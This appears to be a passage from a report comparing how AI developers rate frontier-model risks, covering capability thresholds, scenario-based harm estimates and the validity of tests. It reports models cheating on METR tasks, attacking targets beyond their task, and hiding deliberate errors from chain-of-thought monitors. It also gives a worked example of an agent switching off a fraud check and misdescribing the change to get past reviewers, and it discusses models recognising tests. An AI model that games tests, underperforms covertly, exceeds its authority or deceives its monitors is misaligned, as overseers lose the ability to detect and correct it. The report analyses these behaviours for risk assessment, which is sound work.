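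The solved challenges, the working attacks and the hours they took are measurements, but the rating also required judgement. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without giving a number for "many" or a test for "hardened". OpenAI describes two targets from its own expert tests, one browser and one operating system. A stricter reader could have cited Irregular's results and kept Astra at High. OpenAI's more cautious reading seems right, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a real attacker may spend longer than 29 hours.

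### The biology thresholds

For biology, OpenAI has numerical thresholds that it calls indicative. It assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, so its four tests for the High level ask how to troubleshoot experiments. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile score among human experts. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score for the experts' most common answers.

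Astra refuses some of the questions because OpenAI trained it to. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test for the High level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
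| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passes three of the four tests if refusals count as correct, and two if they don't. OpenAI counted three and treated Astra as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies with real participants might eventually change this conclusion. The percentages are measurements, but OpenAI had to judge where to put the thresholds, how to treat refusals and whether three passes were enough. It also judged that a model that can correct an expert's protocol could help a novice make a weapon, which is probably the largest step in the argument.

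The Critical level concerns new biological threats, and OpenAI tests for it with harmless stand-ins. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package their genetic material. Astra's predictions correlated with the laboratory results at 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 and almost identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. Astra also missed the thresholds on three new tests, for which OpenAI drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set. It concluded that Astra did not reach the Critical level in biology.

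Astra stayed below the High capability level in AI self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026, has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. At CB-1, the policy calls for filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against model theft. Under version 3, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which combine evidence on abilities, threats and safeguards into an overall assessment.

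Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Much like OpenAI's finding that Astra was High but not Critical in biology, this involves both measurement and judgement. A developer can measure how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, or how much better volunteers plan an experiment with its help, but it can't ethically test whether the model would "significantly help" someone build a weapon. A developer may also treat a model as reaching a level as a precaution, applying that level's safeguards because it can't show that the model is below it, even if it hasn't shown that the model reaches it.

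Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. DeepMind runs early warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a level. When a model reaches one, DeepMind plans to strengthen security and limit the model's use, and it reviews a written argument for the model's safety before release.

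A major difference between the developers is which risks they choose to rate. OpenAI's framework has no level for manipulation, which DeepMind's framework and the EU Code both cover. A customer who read only the levels might mistake this omission for a finding that an OpenAI model posed no such risk.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is harder to fit into levels because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The three developers each rate it differently.

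OpenAI has no High or Critical level for loss of control. Its 2025 framework puts several of the relevant abilities in "Research Categories", either because OpenAI can't yet measure them rigorously or because they matter mainly in that they could weaken other safeguards. These include a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and its ability to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it. If a model is High or Critical in any of the three main areas, OpenAI also requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend). In practice, OpenAI therefore mostly treats loss of control as an additional danger of models that are already dangerous for another reason.

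The evidence on Astra shows why a single grade would be difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to build traps to tempt a model into doing something similar. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the trap in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

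Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When testers told Astra to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as in alternating upper and lower case, it complied 61% of the time in passages of moderate length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, they told each model to give wrong answers on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors on one set of questions, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

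These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed to hide, and other monitors did better. In a test where Astra had to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's services, it almost never got past a specialised monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions. Astra seems to break rules less often than its predecessor, but OpenAI would have more trouble noticing if it did. An overall grade would have to weigh these two findings against each other, and there is no agreed way to do that.

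Anthropic does give an overall grade in words. In its July 2026 system card, it rated misalignment risk "very low", and it has since raised the grade to "low". It supports these grades with a written argument. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, for example, Anthropic considered whether the model appeared to have harmful goals, whether it could carry out a harmful plan without being caught, and what the company's safeguards would stop, and then chose the wording that seemed to fit.

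A grade like this can rise for several reasons. The new model may behave worse, or it may behave equally well but be capable of more damage. The company may have given it wider access, or discovered that its monitors miss more than it had assumed. These reasons call for different responses, and a reader can't tell from the word "low" which one applies or how much the risk has grown. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the chance of disaster went from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

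Some evidence should change the grade whatever the grading method. If a model hid an unauthorised action from its monitors during real use, that would be a strong reason to raise the grade. If outside experts tried hard to get a model past its monitors and failed, that would be a reason to lower it. Readers can check a grade more easily when the company names such evidence in advance, much as the EU Code requires in Model Reports.

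Google DeepMind has taken a third approach and drafted capability levels for this risk. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, DeepMind could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. DeepMind's main proposed safeguard is automatic monitoring of the model's chain of thought, which works only while the model cannot do its dangerous reasoning without writing it down.

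Astra's system card reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra solved about half of the problems that would take a person 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. But if the figure is roughly right, safeguards that depend on written reasoning are losing some of their value. This result would count as evidence about a capability level under DeepMind's approach and as one part of a wider argument under Anthropic's, so the conclusions the two companies drew from it could not be compared directly.

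### Why developers use levels

The best argument for capability levels is that developers can test an ability before anyone has been harmed. A developer can test now whether an AI model can break into a browser, but nobody can observe the yearly probability that the model will help cause a pandemic. OpenAI makes the related point in its framework that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

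Levels also let a company commit itself before it knows the test results. OpenAI published its definition of Critical more than a year before it tested Astra. Outsiders can also run their own tests of a model's abilities, as Irregular did, so they can dispute a claim about ability much more easily than a claim that the chance of catastrophe is 0.02%.

### Ability is not risk

Models at the same capability level can pose very different risks. Suppose two developers have models that are equally good at attacking hardened systems. One gives access only to vetted security companies, where 10 people would misuse it. The other lets anyone download its model, and 5,000 people would misuse it. If each of these people has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a major attack, the first developer should expect 0.001 major attacks a year and the second 0.5, which is 500 times as many.

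Under OpenAI's framework, assigning a capability level is only the first step. OpenAI must also consider how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place, and decide whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework doesn't define numerically. The level therefore resembles an inherent risk rating based on capability alone, and the decision about safeguards resembles a residual risk rating that can only be yes or no.

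A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't show how close a model is to crossing it. Models that scored 0.10 and 0.59 on the AAV test would both be "Not Critical in biology", since the threshold is 0.600. OpenAI publishes the scores, so readers can see that Astra reached 0.528. But they can't tell whether the remaining gap represents a few months of progress or several years, because the threshold was a preliminary judgement and the test measures a stand-in for the dangerous ability.

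The same problem occurs within the Critical level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, as Critical. According to OpenAI, the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A model with ten times that ability would get the same rating, because Critical is the top level.

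Developers also choose both the tests and the thresholds. OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical biology when it introduced the new ones. It had reasonable grounds. For example, one test compared the model's designs with another program's predictions instead of laboratory results. Astra was far below the threshold on both retired tests too, so the change didn't affect its rating. Still, a company with a model near a threshold would have a reason to make such changes, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it made them to improve the science or to avoid a higher rating.

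The criteria for choosing risks cause a less obvious distortion. OpenAI sets levels only for risks it can measure, so a poorly understood risk has no level that would trigger a promised response. This is reasonable for a test but odd for a safety policy, because poor understanding is usually a reason for more caution. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally in the 2026 survey that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often misaligned with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

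### A proposal for shared risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating models by expected harm instead. The memo came out of an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each tier would cover a range of likelihood and severity and have safeguards set in advance. The tiers might be named "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable".

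They illustrate the idea with invented figures. Society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. To place a model, the company would start from test results like OpenAI's and add information about who might misuse the model, what those people could already do, and how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Governments would have to supply some of this information, since an AI company is poorly placed to study terrorist groups. The two developers in the earlier example would then probably fall into different tiers, because the estimate would account for the number of people with access.

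A model's tier could also change even if its abilities did not. If someone discovered a new way to bypass the safeguards on a model already on sale, its risk would rise, and the company would have to add safeguards until the model returned to its old tier. Caputo and colleagues also want a margin for error around each boundary between tiers, with larger margins where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is more severe.

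They think cybersecurity is the best place to start. Companies already record many attacks, and minor AI-assisted attacks on weak systems will probably come before major attacks on strong ones, which would give analysts data to learn from. A company would use scenarios for risks that nobody can quantify, and go back to capability levels if scenarios didn't work either.

The proposal would make companies easier to compare, and regulators could begin to add up the risk from all of them. But it leaves the hardest decisions open, including where to put the boundaries between tiers. Caputo and colleagues think the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, but how they would do so is unsettled. The proposal also doesn't settle whether a regulator should prescribe the safeguards for each tier or let companies choose the cheapest combination that lowers the risk enough. The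 second option would encourage companies to invent better safeguards, but regulators would have to trust the companies' estimates of how well those safeguards work.

How to weigh a model's benefits is also unsettled. A model that speeds up medical research might save more lives than it endangers, and the memo accepts that tiers should eventually account for this. It advises waiting because nobody can yet predict how much a particular model would help cure a disease, or compare that with deaths from a possible attack.

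Shared tiers would probably help least with loss of control. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that its severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. A company that followed their advice would therefore use scenarios for this risk. If it couldn't make the scenarios precise enough to distinguish the tiers, it would return to testing what the model can do.

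## Estimating harm from scenarios

To rate a model by expected harm, as the proposed risk tiers require, a company has to turn test results into an estimate of damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which the non-profit SaferAI published in December, describes a six-step method for doing this. An analyst describes how a harm could happen, estimates each part of that scenario numerically and combines the estimates. The result might be a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year. A company or regulator can compare that figure with a limit, which they couldn't do with a capability level alone.

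### An invented example

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 10 small firms a year with ransomware, software that locks a firm's files until it pays. If 2% of the attacks succeed and each successful attack costs the firm €0.5 million, the expected damage is 100 × 10 × 2% × €0.5 million = €10 million a year.

A new AI model then draws 20 more groups into the business, lets each group attack 15 firms a year and raises the success rate to 3%. The expected damage is now 120 × 15 × 3% × €0.5 million = €27 million a year. The last column of the table shows how far each multiplier could plausibly differ from the best guess.

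| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 |
| Damage per success | €0.5 million | €0.5 million | 1.0 | Fixed |
| Expected yearly damage | €10 million | €27 million | 2.7 | 1.1 to about 11 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the damage nearly triples. A developer that had measured only the success rate would have expected the damage to rise by half. The range of the damage estimate is also much wider than the range of any single multiplier. The damage is €11 million a year if all three multipliers are at their lowest and about €112 million if they are all at their highest.

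The extremes are unlikely if the multipliers vary independently. If every value within each range is also equally likely, about 90% of combinations multiply the damage by between 2 and 8, and the average is 4.5. This average is higher than the product of the best guesses, 2.7, because each best guess is in the lower half of its range. A company that multiplied only the best guesses would therefore underestimate the expected damage by 40%.

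But the multipliers probably don't vary independently. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more groups have a reason to attack, so high values tend to occur together and the upper extreme becomes more likely.

The ranges also show what to study next. The success rate has the widest range, and a study that narrowed its multiplier to 1.0–1.5 would halve the top of the overall range, from about 11 to 5.6.

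### The six steps

The analyst first chooses which scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. They then looked for realistic scenarios that had been common in the past and in which AI would help the attacker. These criteria ruled out, for example, a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence contractor.

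In the second step, analysts break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the stages of a successful attack and the damage. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and for analysts to match to a specific test. But a list of stages will miss some routes that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question, so analysts have to stop splitting before these omissions outweigh the benefits of narrower questions.

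The third step uses crime statistics, incident reports and case studies to estimate a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful AI. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test whether one reviewer would catch errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, although the test was small.

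In the fourth step, the analyst links each factor to evidence about AI models, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The benchmark should be relevant, well regarded, and hard enough that current models still fail much of it. Studies that compare people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive, and each applies to only one model, which is soon out of date.

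The fifth step estimates how AI changes each factor. The experts look at one benchmark task, imagine a hypothetical model that can solve it and every easier task more than nine times out of ten, and estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this model could write the malware it needs. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve relating test performance to success rate, so the company can place a new model on the curve without asking the experts again. This is the method's most useful feature for systems that change every few months.

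The sixth step combines the estimates. If an attacker must complete every stage, the analyst multiplies the stages' probabilities. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. For two independent routes with chances of 30% and 20%, this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from an expert's range and calculates the damage. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, because a mixture of several experts' assumptions might not describe a coherent attack.

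### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios and measures all harm in dollars. In the simplest, an amateur uses fake emails to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the most advanced, a leading state's cyber unit steals designs for missiles and aircraft. The others cover two kinds of theft from smaller organisations, an attack that floods a bank's website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

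The team used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of security puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests social engineering (deceiving people), so the team had to extrapolate its estimates for that part of an attack from technical skill.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. That scenario has ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to consider 50 cases. For each case, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between them, and their reasons. The study used a two-round variant of the Delphi method. Between rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters,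 people with strong records in forecasting contests.

Experts at the workshop disagreed about questions that a hacking test could not settle. Some thought AI would bring many more criminals into ransomware. Others replied that the main barrier is getting into an established gang, and pointed out that the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be better at getting victims to pay. It might find more damaging data to threaten them with, but payment also depends on company policy, and the police have professional negotiators.

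For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. The model gave only one round of estimates, because a second round had not noticeably improved them in early experiments. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because such differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more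 capable model, which makes no sense given the assumption that the more capable model can do everything the other can.

The human answers had problems too. One expert's value with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for all five ability levels of one factor. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some of the outliers were about as confident as the experts near the average.

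### What the nine models estimated

The team ran each scenario at two levels of AI ability. The first was that of the best models available in October 2025, which solved about half of the tasks in Cybench and an eighth of those in BountyBench. The second was that of a future model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the October 2025 level, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the invoice fraud scenario. The future model raised the risk much further. The chance of a successful attack increased in all but two scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the change across the nine. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Frontier models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the October 2025 results probably understate what attackers could do with current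 models.

The ranges around these estimates were wide. In the ransomware scenario, the average increase in the simulation based on the human experts was above the middle half of the results, because a minority of very bad outcomes raised it. A company would need to report both figures, since the average exaggerates the typical outcome and the middle half leaves out most of what the company should worry about.

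In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

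An invented example shows how this can lower the estimate. For quantities, the method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline damage runs from $1 million to $100 million and is most likely $5 million, the average is about $20 million. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $6 million but gives a range of $2–12 million, the average falls by more than two-thirds, to about $6 million, even though the higher value was meant to show that AI makes attacks slightly worse.

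The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, which it considers better suited to comparing scenarios and seeing the direction of change. Even the direction is doubtful in the two scenarios where the risk fell. The team assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve their methods, and both assumptions make the estimates too high. The models probably leave out some of the rarest and largest losses, which makes the estimates too low, and nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel.

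### Applying the method to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe the method can also be used for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The formula has to change because loss of control involves no criminal who decides to attack. One version multiplies the system's tendency to exceed its authority by the number of opportunities it has to do so, the chance that the safeguards fail and the resulting harm.

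Suppose the payments company's agent carries out 1,000 repairs a year that would be easier with the fraud check switched off, and it tries to switch the check off in 1% of them, or 10 times a year. An engineer reviews each change and an automated monitor reads the agent's logs, and each misses 10% of the attempts. If they fail independently, they both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of attempts, or one every ten years. If each missed attempt costs €1 million, the expected loss is €100,000 a year.

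Now suppose that in 5% of the attempts the agent gives a misleading description of its change, and both the engineer and the monitor miss the attempt because they rely on it. Each still misses 10% of all attempts, including these 5%. In the remaining 95%, each independently misses about 5.3%, so both miss about 0.3% of them. Both therefore miss 5% + 95% × 0.3%, or about 5.3% of all attempts. The expected loss rises to €0.53 million a year.

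The company would notice this only if it tested the safeguards together on the same attempts, because each one tested separately would still catch 90%. Adding another safeguard that relied on the same description would hardly help. Three such safeguards would still miss about 5% of attempts, while a calculation that assumed independence would give 0.1%.

If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the test results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once analysts include it in their calculations.

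Loss of control also lacks a natural baseline. Criminals used ransomware before they had AI, so an analyst can start from known losses and estimate how much AI multiplies them. But without an AI agent, there is no risk that the agent will switch off the fraud check, so the baseline is zero and the analyst has to estimate the whole risk. The cyber team had a similar problem with attacks that don't yet happen, such as amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant.

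The curve from test performance to risk is also less reliable here. It seems safe to assume that a more capable model helps a criminal at least as much as a less capable one, but a model's harmful tendencies don't necessarily increase with its ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved better in OpenAI's test for unauthorised attacks. A company would have to measure these tendencies again for each new model.

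Harm is probably the hardest factor to estimate. If 999 out of 1,000 failures cost €1 million and the other costs €10 billion, the average is about €11 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical failure will say €1 million. The three values that experts give in the six-step method describe their uncertainty about the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those losses separately. For loss of control, such losses may account for most of the risk.

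### Searching from both ends

A scenario model can only include harms that somebody has thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) put more effort into searching for possible harms. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. Engineers at a nuclear plant trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each, often from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

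An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing its risks to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In their method, assessors work forwards from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and ask what harm could follow. They also work backwards from serious harms to society and ask how the system could contribute.

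The forward and backward searches can each find risks that the other misses. For the payments agent, the forward search might start from its ability to edit code and lead to a payout limit that no longer works. The backward search might start from thousands of shops going unpaid and lead to a damaged payout file, which nobody had connected with the agent.

The assessors then place likelihood and severity in bands that each span roughly a factor of ten. In Murray and colleagues' summary of the approach, the likelihood for misuse is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone then misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example, invented values of 90%, 10% and 1% give 0.09%, which the assessor would record as a band such as 0.01–0.1%. A workbook combines the bands for all the risks into a report card, and the assessors document their evidence and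 assumptions alongside it.

Broad bands record weak evidence more honestly than a single percentage but, as in a risk matrix, a safeguard may reduce a risk without moving it to a lower band. The search can also produce more scenarios than anyone can analyse, and Murray and colleagues call choosing among them potentially overwhelming. By contrast, their own method covers too little, because they had to make each scenario so specific that even nine don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. A company with enough staff could use the two-way search to find its risks, then build detailed models only for the few that seem largest.

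### Are the numbers worth having?

A board that sees a figure of €27 million may mistake it for a measurement and forget that the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.1 to 11. Reporting the range helps, but the range is also a matter of opinion, and nine experts who agree can all be wrong. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. Reviewers who receive a finished baseline may also stay too close to its figures, a bias that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

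Missing scenarios are a more serious problem, because any harm left out of the model counts as zero. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past because it expected new kinds to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. About seven months after the method came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal involved. The nine models covered misuse and were never meant to include such a case, but a company that treated their total as its whole cyber risk would have left out this kind of incident.

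The method can also take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, which is why the team turned to simulated experts. A frontier developer can commit that much time, but the payments company probably can't. It could still do a simple version in an afternoon, with three or four factors and a range for each.

The best reply to these objections is that explicit numbers show where people disagree, which vague words can hide. Suppose two managers both say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware losses. If they write down their multipliers, they may find that they agree on the number of groups and attacks, but one expects the success rate to rise by a fifth and the other expects it to triple. They can then look for evidence on that question.

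Others can check the numbers against later events, as they can with the grades in a risk matrix. For instance, the ransomware scenarios for small and large firms both predict that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies could see a rise that large in their data, but they may struggle to identify its cause because AI models, attackers and defences all change at the same time.

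This reply works well against the charge that the numbers are worthless, but it does little about missing scenarios, since people can only compare estimates of risks that are in the model. It also applies only if a company publishes the individual estimates and the reasons for them. If a developer announced only the final €27 million, readers would have no way to dispute that precise-looking figure.

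Murray and colleagues don't name any AI developer that uses such a model to decide on releases, and describe capability thresholds as the usual practice. Researchers from the technology company Cisco and the security company Irregular helped write the cyber report, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted the method. A related study used incident records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security business Mandiant. It identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for them. Defenders can use this to see where AI helps attackers most, but to estimate the harm, a company would still need to know how many attackers there are and how much damage they do.

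## How far test results support a score

Capability levels and scenario estimates both start from test results, so an error in a test carries over into the rating. The errors can be large. In June 2026, one scoring decision changed a model's estimated ability by a factor of more than 20.

### Scoring rules

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected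 answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

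Whether to count cheating as failure or success depends on what the score is for. Counting it as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task properly. Counting it as success overstates Sol's programming skill, but it might suit a company that wants to know whether an agent will reach its goal by any means. For loss of control, the register should list the cheating rate separately, because it directly measures how often the agent breaks rules to finish a task.

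METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. Models that don't cheat are also approaching the limits of the test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a strong model's result can depend on a handful of tasks.

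The choice of grader also matters because developers often have one AI model grade another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the evaluators in that card came from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A company can check for this cheaply by having people regrade a sample of the runs.

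### The test set-up

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. The best-documented example of a harness affecting test results comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The games don't test for anything dangerous, but the same problem arises in tests that do.

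ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% on a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. On that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness.

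OpenAI had already noticed the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the company's explanation.

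ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness score lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A deployer should prefer results from the harness it will use. A developer rating misuse risk needs results from the best harness that a determined attacker could get.

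Readers can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra's score was nearly 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but eight times Sol's when both used the same harness.

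The wording of the task can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The payments company could use the lower figure only if its staff always wrote equally explicit instructions, and they probably wouldn't.

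Some set-up errors are plain mistakes. For example, OpenAI misconfigured a health test and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell the two apart. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

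Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to notice by itself. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The study also does not show whether models act on what they notice.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, measured how often models mention being tested without being asked about it. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned it in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Anthropic similarly reported significantly more of these remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models.

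The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a September 2025 finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined that link in depth in just one model.

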